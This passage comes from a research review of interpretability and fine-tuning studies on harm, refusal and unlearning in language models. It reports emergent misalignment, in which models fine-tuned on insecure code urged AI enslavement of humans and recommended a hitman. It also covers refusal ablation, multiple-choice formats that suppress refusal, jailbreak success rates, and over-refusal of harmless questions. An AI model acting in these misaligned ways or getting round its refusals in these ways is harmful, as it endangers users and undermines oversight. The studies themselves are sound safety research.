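Probes for chemical and biological misuse have the same weakness. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that a few high-scoring technical terms could trigger a false alarm in earlier probes, even though those probes had been trained on plenty of harmless text from these fields. They changed the training so that a probe needed evidence from several parts of a conversation to flag it as harmful. With false alarms fixed at 1%, the new probes caught about 36% more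 harmful conversations. Harmful intent tends to leave evidence in more than one place, unlike hazardous terms, which seem to produce isolated spikes in a probe's score.

None of these experiments changes the model's activations, so the causal evidence comes from the traced refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where suppressing the general harmful-request features left the model's knowledge of the chemical danger intact. A broader test could use *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which contains benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. These versions are meant to differ only in intent, so copying activations from one to another could show where intent begins to affect the reply.

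### Dangerous knowledge and answer format

Knowing a dangerous fact also differs from judging a question about it. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the same questions with and without answer options. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

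The models refused some of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions. They answered those versions about equally well whether or not they refused the open ones. A good multiple-choice score therefore shows that a model has the knowledge, but is weak evidence of whether it would refuse to share it in an ordinary conversation.

For questions that Llama usually refused, its activations had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of about 0.11 when the questions were open-ended and under 0.04 when they were multiple-choice, which is close to the figure for harmless prompts. The difference was much smaller in Qwen. Disabling the parts of Llama that select an answer letter raised the probability of a typical refusal opening from under 1% to about 5%. This suggests that choosing an answer competes with refusing, though it restored only a little of the lost refusal.

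A control experiment better tests whether knowledge and refusal are separate. Ablating Llama's refusal direction made the model less likely to refuse the open questions but left its multiple-choice answers essentially unchanged, so refusal can change without the knowledge changing. The study didn't measure a harmfulness direction, so it doesn't show whether the model still judges a question to be hazardous when answering it in multiple-choice form.

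### Changing the rule but not the case

Finding a representation of policy violation requires changing the rule while keeping the case the same, as Sadhu and colleagues did.

They started with cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. They computed a direction from compliant and violating cases in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, then repeated the process with the rule removed or replaced:

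| Text given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Case with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Case with no rule | 0.955 |
| Case with a rule from another area | 0.955 |
| Rule with no case | 0.563 |

The direction detected violations just as well without the rule. Four other models gave similar results. A direction computed from positive and negative film reviews scored 0.914 on the same cases, so much of the "violation" signal may reflect how bad a case sounds.

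A second test made such shortcuts useless. It had 200 sets of two rules and two cases, such as these limits for accounts that qualify for simplified checks at a bank:

| Rule | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | violation | allowed |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | allowed | violation |

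Each rule and each case appears once with each answer, so neither alone predicts the answer. The original direction scored 0.50–0.54, about chance, in three models. Probes trained on these sets did little better; the best reached an AUC of 0.67, in Qwen3-8B.

Llama-3.1-8B also scored at chance when it had to give an immediate verdict. When it could reason step by step, its AUC rose to 0.849, and it got all four answers right in 74% of a sample of 40 sets, compared with about 6% from guessing. The model can evidently apply the rule, but the answer may not be readable from its activations until it has written out some reasoning. Probing the activations after that reasoning would test this.

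Models built to check text against a policy can fail too. Sadhu and colleagues tested Latent Policy Guard, which identified the relevant rule in 91–95% of cases, but replacing that rule with one that permitted the conduct changed only 7% of its "unsafe" verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case of the opposite failure, in which rewording a policy without changing its meaning flipped a model's verdict from safe to unsafe.

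These results concern rules written in the prompt. A chat model learns its developer's policy during training, so it could represent "the kind of request I should decline" even if it can't immediately apply a new rule. *Refusal Steering* (2025) may be a place to look for this representation, because it steers refusals on sensitive topics in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. It infers that refusal doesn't lie along a single direction because the steering vector's weight is spread over many entries. That doesn't follow, since a single direction can have many non-zero entries.

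### Requests that are barred but harmless

Some harm taxonomies include tailored financial advice and political campaigning. Answering a question about index funds or writing a campaign slogan needn't hurt anyone, but a developer may forbid it to avoid legal trouble or stay out of politics. Researchers can therefore use these categories to test whether a supposed harm signal tracks damage to people or whatever the developer forbids.

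The evidence that some categories are only matters of policy is suggestive at best. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers made Llama refuse most harmless financial questions, which suggests that financial advice is one such category. The category residuals for financial advice and campaigning had little effect on judged harm, but the same was true of those for fraud and malware, so a weak residual doesn't show that a category is only a matter of policy.

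Sadhu and colleagues also report that directions from safety datasets barely transfer to compliance datasets (average AUC 0.48) or vice versa (0.55). These averages hide large differences among the compliance datasets. The safety direction scored 0.78 on the main collection of rule violations but only about 0.3 on two sets of professional questions about finance and law. The direction from the main collection also transferred poorly to those two sets (0.47 and 0.40), although all three count as compliance data. The poor transfer between safety and compliance could therefore come from differences between datasets rather than a separation between harm and policy violation.

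A cleaner experiment would vary harm and policy independently:

| Request | The stated policy bars it | The stated policy allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between bonds and an index fund | harmless violation | harmless and allowed |
| Write a phishing email | harmful violation | harmful but allowed |

A harmfulness direction should distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones (the rows), and a policy direction should distinguish allowed requests from prohibited ones (the columns). Researchers could then steer the model along each direction and ask it separately whether the request could hurt someone and whether the policy allows it.

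### Which notions have come apart

Researchers have separated some of these notions causally, but for others they have only compared probes or directions.

| Notions compared | Evidence of separation |
|---|---|
| Judging harm and refusing | Causal in several models, though the degree varies |
| Hazardous subject and harmful request | Causal for selected prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, correlational in Schwarz's five models |
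| Dangerous knowledge and refusing | Causal in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal changed and knowledge didn't |
| Writing toxic words and explaining them | Causal in Gemma 2 2B, based on reading replies |
| Toxicity and harmfulness | Correlational only |
| Policy violation and harmfulness | Correlational only, with mixed results |
| Toxicity and policy violation | Correlational only, and the toxicity direction scores 0.81 on the main set of rule violations |
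| Danger and toxicity | Apparently untested |
| Danger and policy violation | Apparently untested |

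## Fine-tuning experiments on how safety and harm generalise

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. It can test whether different kinds of harm share representations without anyone finding those representations first. If fraud, weapons and hate speech share something that training changes, training a model on one of them should change how it handles the others. Otherwise, each kind of harm will need its own training.

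Some fine-tuning experiments teach models one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and others teach them to refuse one narrow kind of request. The effects spread widely in both cases. This spread alone isn't evidence of a common concept of harm, because training on one harm could change how a model handles another through a shared refusal signal or a general change of character.

### From insecure code to violent advice

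In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that had a security vulnerability and no comment pointing it out. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rated 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o, an effect called emergent misalignment. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and one recommended a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

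In one control experiment, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained on these answers didn't become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention the examples imply matters more than their content.

In the other, they compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, while the compliant models helped with them but didn't show the same broad misalignment. So a model's willingness to help a user cause harm can change separately from its tendency to give harmful answers unprompted. Orgad and colleagues' pruning results are consistent with this. Removing weights chosen using narrow bad advice substantially reduced emergent misalignment, while removing weights chosen using answers to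 harmful requests had a much smaller effect.

The effect also appeared in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained, so it doesn't require safety training. Misaligned answers were more common when the format resembled the training data. The insecure-code models gave more of them when they had to write their answers as Python strings. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and found the most misalignment when a question had the same structure as the training prompts.

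### Directions in separately fine-tuned models

If different bad datasets change a model in the same way, the changes should point in similar directions. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025 by taking each fine-tuned model's direction to be the difference in means between its misaligned and aligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and that Soligo and colleagues concluded the models had converged on one representation of misalignment.

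Li and colleagues suspected that the similarity depended on the datasets, which all consisted of people asking for advice. They repeated the comparison with other formats in 32-billion-parameter Olmo and Qwen models. In one dataset, the assistant says it has unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice as code while keeping its content.

| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
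|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The direction for bad medical advice is much closer to the one for unpopular tastes than to the one for the same medical advice written as code. Unpopular tastes, such as liking recorder solos, are harmless, so high cosine similarity between these directions is poor evidence of a shared concept of harm. Much of the similarity may come from the conversational format.

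Li and colleagues also ablated directions in the Olmo model that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction derived from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.3%. Removing a direction that represented misalignment in general should have lowered the rate. The size of the increase is harder to interpret without a random direction for comparison.

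### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause. As OpenAI researchers, they could study GPT-4o's activations directly. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset caused broad misalignment.

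To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers compared the average activity of 2.1 million features before and after it. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most influenced misalignment.

The strongest feature was the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

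"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. On this account, fine-tuning that rewards bad advice about cars strengthens such a character because doing so makes that advice more likely, and this also brings out the character's other habits. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

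In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the text behind these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Misalignment takes several forms even among these features. Several of Wang and colleagues' ten features concern sarcasm or satire. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with a satire feature made it state falsehoods. Models trained on different datasets also misbehaved in different ways, and the insecure-code model was the most unusual.

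The nearly orthogonal directions that Li and colleagues found could still share a feature. Suppose two directions of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along a toxic persona feature, and their remaining components are orthogonal to each other. The directions' cosine similarity is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but the shared feature might cause most of the misaligned answers in both models.

### Shared attention heads

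Two models could have similar directions but compute them with different parts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether the parts are the same. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on encouragement of extreme sports. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction from pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

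They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned copy into the original model. They ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model's activations at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top fives would be less than one in a thousand.

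To test whether these heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

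The heads clearly contribute, though less in the medical model. The researchers also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned copy to another, and measured the effect on how much more probable a fixed misaligned answer was than an aligned one. On average, the moved outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the receiving model's own effect, so the heads have roughly the same function in all three copies.

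This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar directions are, but it is narrow. The generation test used nine prompts with 16 answers each. All three copies started from the same weights, and their datasets all consist of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues also found high similarity. Running the test on an insecure-code model would show whether the heads carry misalignment or something about giving advice.

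### A concept of harm, a persona or an easy solution

The evidence is weakest for a shared concept of harm. Such a concept would explain why training on bad medical advice leads to violent suggestions, but it does not easily explain the control results. Training on insecure code that the user asked for did not cause broad misalignment, even though the code is just as insecure. Neither did training on answers to openly harmful requests, which ought to activate a concept of harm strongly. Training on unpopular tastes did cause broad misalignment, although such tastes harm no one.

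A persona account fits these results better. A programmer who secretly plants vulnerabilities is a bad character, but writing them for a security class doesn't suggest bad character. Someone who professes horrible taste in music might be deliberately contrarian. The steering results are also causal evidence for the persona account.

Li and colleagues object that emergent misalignment doesn't behave like a persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less evil for prompts further from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

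When Li and colleagues instead told models to act evil, the models showed no such pattern on average, with a correlation of −0.08. They infer that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to a general evil persona. But that average combines four very different results, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the instruction to be evil produced about the same correlation as fine-tuning. A system prompt also applies equally to every question, whereas fine-tuning could teach a model to adopt a persona mainly in situations like those in its training data. Their argument therefore counts against a persona that is always on, but not against one that depends on context.

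The third reading concerns why training finds a broad solution when a narrow one would do. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad medical advice is 2G + M, where G is a general tendency towards bad behaviour and M applies only to medical questions. G has the larger coefficient because pretraining has already built a strong route from it to many kinds of answer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each quantity in proportion to its coefficient, so it raises G by 2 for every 1 it adds to M:

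| | Contribution from G | Contribution from M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Any other question | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 | 4 |

Most of what the model learns from medical examples then applies everywhere. This account is compatible with the persona account, since G could be a persona, a concept of harm, or a tendency to say whatever a good assistant wouldn't.

Some evidence suggests that models learn broad misalignment more easily than a narrow version. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a full example of bad advice, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning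 schedules to reach a narrower solution, but found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This shows only that changing the schedule didn't readily lead to a narrow solution, which may still be possible.

The effect also seems easy to reverse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, though the model trained on it was still more likely to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that one fast reversal was largely an effect of differences in answer length between datasets, which is a reason for caution about others. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

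### Refusal before safety training

Something similar may explain how refusal training spreads, because models can refuse harmful requests before they have had that training. When a prompt presented them as an assistant, the base versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

In Gemma and Qwen, base and chat models seem to refuse by much the same mechanism. Adding a refusal direction from the chat model to the base model made it refuse, and ablating that direction nearly eliminated refusals. Chat training apparently strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

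These two models may have learned to refuse from their pretraining data, because by then the web contained many of ChatGPT's replies, and developers sometimes add model-written conversations. LLaMA 1 is a better test because its training data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and steering often made it claim it didn't understand or couldn't help. Ablating the refusal direction didn't stop it from refusing. So a model can learn a general tendency to decline from ordinary text, but modern chat models may refuse through a different mechanism.

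### Refusals of harms left out of training

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested whether training a model to respond safely to one kind of harm also protects against others. They first trained a version of Mistral 7B only to be helpful, and it gave harmful answers to 92% of test requests. They then fine-tuned copies of this model, each on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe ones. Depending on the copy, the safe answers concerned only harassment, only illegal acts, or a mixture of harms.

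A larger model wrote the safe answers by criticising and revising harmful ones according to a "constitution", a list of ethical principles. The researchers used four constitutions, three based on ethical theories and one that told the model to defer to humans. The table gives the share of harmful answers to HarmBench requests, averaged over the four:

| Kind of request | Before safety training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Mixture of harms |
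|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 86% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Illegal acts | 93% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 39% | 9% | 10% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 32% | 15% | 12% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 27% | 20% | 9% |

Two of these results are the most secure because Del Pinal and colleagues screened the training data for the harm being tested. The harassment examples contained no chemical or biological requests, and the examples of illegal acts contained no misinformation. Training on harassment cut harmful answers about chemical and biological topics to between 32% and 44%, depending on the constitution. Training on illegal acts cut harmful answers about misinformation to between 13% and 29%.

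On average, harassment training improved chemical and biological safety about two-thirds as much as the mixture did. For illegal acts and misinformation, it achieved about 86% of the mixture's improvement. Both figures would be close to zero if each harm needed its own training, and close to 100% if one signal covered all harms equally well.

The spread might not come from a representation of harm, though. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse too readily would also score well. The 500 helpful examples make that less likely but don't rule it out. The safe answers also explained what was wrong with a request in general terms, such as dishonesty or damage to other people. Those reasons apply to many harms, and the models may have learned them directly from the text.

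The models learned more than refusal. Before training, one model agreed with duty-based ethics on 63% of test statements. This rose to 96% after harassment training with a constitution based on duties, and fell to 32% with a constitution based on consequences. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that narrow safety training can bring out a whole ethical persona, the reverse of what happens in emergent misalignment. A simpler possibility is that the models picked up the constitutions' vocabulary, some of which reappears in their answers.

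### Reasons and stock phrases

What a refusal says affects how it generalises. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the answers in a safety dataset into a stock phrase, such as an apology, and the reasons for refusing. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

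| Safety answers contain | AdvBench requests answered | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase only | 3% | 48% |
| Stock phrase and reasons | 2% | 39% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% | 80% |

All four versions taught the model to refuse nearly all the harmful requests, but the stock phrase also made it refuse many harmless ones. For example, a model trained with the phrase wouldn't properly explain how to blow up a balloon. Llama did slightly worse on another test when trained on reasons alone, answering 6% of malicious requests instead of 2%.

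The meaning of the phrase matters little. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless questions, nearly as few as with a real refusal. If the safety examples all open the same way, the model can sort requests at the first word of its reply, and alarming vocabulary is an easy way to sort them. Using 15 different refusal phrases raised the figure to 55%. Models can therefore learn very different things and still give few harmful answers, and a test needs harmless questions that resemble harmful ones to reveal the difference.

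The researchers also tested whether this effect is limited to the words in the training data. In each version, they added the stock phrase only to answers to requests containing one keyword. They then asked 50 harmless questions for each of five keywords. Adding the phrase to answers to "shoot" requests cut the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered from 88% to 72%, while the share was 88% or 90% in the other versions. For "steal", the share fell from 64% to 52%, with no drop in the other versions.

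Kim and Kim conclude that the effect is specific to the keyword, but "money" is an exception. The share of harmless "money" questions that Llama answered fell from 60% to 42% in all four versions where the phrase was attached to another keyword, and to 36% when it was attached to "money" itself. So some of the caution spread, but it seems to spread unevenly, which is hard to explain if training simply strengthens one refusal signal for everything.

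### Whether fine-tuning acts on a shared refusal signal

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe across many kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues argue that this happens because fine-tuning acts on a refusal signal that all harms share. In their account, the representations of harm are more specific to each category, and fine-tuning leaves them largely intact.

The best evidence for the first part is that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusal. Cao and colleagues produced 138 fine-tuned models from such data, most with only 1,600 examples. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. The data contained no fraud or weapons requests that could teach a model that those harms are acceptable, so the natural explanation is that fine-tuning changed something more general. As the section on probes described, a probe could still detect harmful requests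 in a model that had almost stopped refusing them.

The harm signal may have weakened even though the probe succeeded, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmful requests score 8 on a harm direction, harmless ones score 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. If fine-tuning halves every score, harmful requests score 4 and the model answers them. Every harmful request still scores above every harmless one, so the AUC is still 1.

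Fine-tuning might also leave the harmfulness and refusal signals intact but weaken the connection between them. Adding the refusal direction would then still make the model refuse, but adding the harmfulness direction no longer would. A method such as Chua and colleagues' HARC, which trains harmfulness and refusal to move together, would address the weakened connection.

The claim about categories has less support. Park and colleagues found category-specific signals that can change a model's judgement of harm, but they found them in models that had not yet had this kind of fine-tuning. The uneven transfer in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment is consistent with a shared refusal signal that has partly separate inputs. Harassment training could strengthen that signal while doing less to strengthen its connection to chemical and biological harm. The uneven transfer is equally consistent with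 a model that has no separate harm signals and generalises according to how similar two requests are.

The hypothesis that fine-tuning damages a refusal signal can only explain why models start to comply with harmful requests. It can't be the main explanation for emergent misalignment, because models fine-tuned on insecure code became dangerous in ordinary conversation while still refusing most harmful requests.

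A direct test would fine-tune a model to accept requests for one kind of harm, such as fraud, and then measure its refusals and harm judgements for every other kind. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the model would also start helping with weapons requests, but would still answer correctly when asked whether those requests could cause harm. Adding the weapons category direction to harmless requests, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether that direction still had the same effect on the model's judgement.

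## What unlearning removes and what it leaves

Like fine-tuning, unlearning can show which harms change together, but it does so by removing something from a model rather than teaching it something new. If removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology also removed its knowledge of dangerous chemistry, the two would probably share a mechanism. Unlearning also has a practical use for developers, since a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model no longer has.

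"Unlearning" covers several aims, and success looks different for each. Here they are for phishing:

| Target | After successful unlearning, the model |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | can't explain how phishing works, however anyone asks |
| Ability to produce a harmful answer | can explain phishing but can't write a convincing phishing email, even after a jailbreak |
| Tendency to comply | could write the email but declines |
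| Recognition of harm | no longer labels the request as harmful |

The last of the four results is unwanted, but it could be a side effect. It is rarely possible to tell from a low score on one test which result occurred. For example, a model that answers questions about phishing with gibberish might have lost its knowledge of phishing, or might only be unable to use it.

### Representation misdirection

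The best-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), aims at knowledge. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge. RMU needs a forget set on the unwanted subjects, in this case biology papers and passages about hacking, and a retain set of ordinary text from Wikipedia. It has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a random direction u of length 1, which stays fixed.
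2. Run forget text through the model and measure how far each token's activation at that layer is from c·u, where c sets the size of the target.
3. Run retain text through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and measure how far apart their activations are.
4. Change the weights in that layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, and repeat for a few hundred batches of text.

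If M(t) is the activation of token t in the model being changed and M₀(t) is its activation in the frozen copy, the loss is

L = mean over forget text of |M(t) − c·u|² + α × mean over retain text of |M(t) − M₀(t)|²

Suppose a forget token has the activation (1, 2) and the target c·u is (6, 8). The squared distance between them is 25 + 36 = 61. With α at 1,200, the value used for the chat model Zephyr-7B, an update that reached the target but moved ordinary activations by 0.1 would reduce the loss from 61 to 1,200 × 0.1² = 12. If the update moved ordinary activations by 0.3, the loss would rise to 108, so training would avoid it.

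An earlier version of RMU pushed activations towards a "novice" direction, computed from prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and their "expert" counterparts. Random directions worked equally well, because the effect came from making the activations larger. RMU therefore adds a large, meaningless signal to the later layers rather than giving the model a beginner's understanding of biology. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as behaving like a switch that is very sensitive to keywords. Once the model detects a hazardous concept, its activations are distorted for the rest of the prompt. If so, the model must still recognise a hazardous subject for the distortion to begin.

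### Subjects that disappear and subjects that survive

*The WMDP Benchmark* applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, so its results show whether the loss spreads to another dangerous subject. These are the percentages of multiple-choice questions that two models answered correctly. Random guessing would score 25%. The harmless subjects come from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

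| Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (targeted) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (targeted) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

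The damage from RMU depended on subject matter rather than on how dangerous the knowledge was. Performance on hazardous chemistry barely changed, while performance on ordinary virology fell to about chance. If RMU had disabled a general representation of hazardous knowledge, performance should have dropped on hazardous chemistry and stayed about the same on ordinary virology.

RMU also works on subjects that have nothing to do with harm. When the same researchers used it to remove law from Zephyr, accuracy on the targeted law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics by only about four points. The unintended loss seems to be larger when the neighbouring subject is closer to the one removed.

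The biology scores are suspiciously low for a model that has only lost knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Someone who knew no biology could use this strategy, yet both unlearned models scored about 31%. RMU probably interferes with how the model reads these questions as well as what it knows.

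### A hundred harmful answers

The results look very different when the forget set contains harmful answers instead of scientific papers. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and used unlearning to make Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B less likely to give harmful answers to half of them. They mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general ability. Their own method, Safe Unlearning, also taught the models to refuse.

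The table shows how often attacks on Llama succeeded on the other 100 requests. Refusal training used the same 100 training requests but taught only refusals. The last row gives the share of harmless XSTest questions the model refused.

| | No defence | Refusal training | RMU | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 91% | 78% | 11% | 1% |
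| Harmful opening supplied | 87% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, an attack that refines its prompt | 80% | 69% | 9% | 15% |
| Harmless questions refused | 4.0% | 4.4% | 11.6% | 29.6% |

Unlearning protected the models almost as well on unseen requests as on those used in training, which Zhang and colleagues call a ripple effect. RMU also had this effect, though it had left chemistry knowledge intact when the forget set was about biology and hacking. The choice of forget set therefore matters at least as much as the choice of method. Answers about theft, bombs and fraud all help someone do harm, rather than sharing a subject as scientific papers do.

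Harmful answers have other things in common as well. Zhang and colleagues found that Safe Unlearning suppressed steps that recur across crimes, such as using a false ID, and openings such as "Here's a plan" when a harmful answer followed. It also suppressed specific content that had not appeared in training. In an answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. On a two-dimensional map of Llama's activations, harmful answers clustered apart from harmless ones, and the researchers suggest that unlearning part of the cluster affects the rest.

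Shared style could explain some of that clustering, because a single uncensored model wrote the harmful answers used for unlearning. But the unlearned models wrote their own answers during the attacks, so style can't be the whole explanation.

Despite the paper's title, unlearning seems to have removed harmful answers more than knowledge. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions on related subjects, such as how cash machines work or what a VPN is legally used for. Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. Similarly, the pruned models could no longer write many harmful answers but could still explain the harm.

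The ripple effect was weaker for some kinds of harm. The researchers tested Llama on 240 requests from 16 risk categories, using an attack that searches for text to append to each request. Many of the failures involved discrimination, hate and toxicity, where the harm may lie in an assumption or tone rather than in instructions. Others involved privacy, sexual content and violence, where the right answer can depend on context or policy. Propaganda was also hard to remove because there are so many ways to write a misleading article. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports a more general problem, that unlearning from a list of harmful examples often fails on harmful requests outside the list. It proposes making a model forget everything except the abilities it needs.

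### Why RMU does poorly on toxicity

In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) compared dangerous knowledge and toxic language directly. They argue that the two need different unlearning methods because models represent them differently. Factual recall depends on fairly specific tokens and layers, while toxicity is spread over many layers.

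A version of RMU modified for removing dangerous knowledge compares activations by cosine similarity instead of distance, and the model learns the balance α during training. The same loss reduced toxicity by only 2–3% when applied to toxic text.

Probes suggested a reason. Atil and colleagues trained a toxicity probe at each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and most pairs of probes from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The toxicity direction changes as the activation passes through the network, so an intervention at one layer can miss much of the signal. Their replacement loss targets several layers at once:

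L_forget = mean over toxic texts of Σᵢ (xᵢ·wᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the activation of the text's last token at layer i, and wᵢ is the toxicity direction from that layer's probe. The loss is zero when the activation has no component along the toxicity direction at any chosen layer. They used nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network, and kept the retain loss from their dangerous-knowledge method. This cut toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

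They also proposed a score that multiplies forgetting by retained knowledge. If a model's toxicity is 0.40 and its MMLU accuracy is 0.64, the toxicity score is (1 − 0.40) × (0.64 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.31. Subtracting 0.25 means that a model reduced to guessing scores zero. Higher is better:

| | Dangerous knowledge: original | RMU | New method | Toxicity: original | RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
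| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
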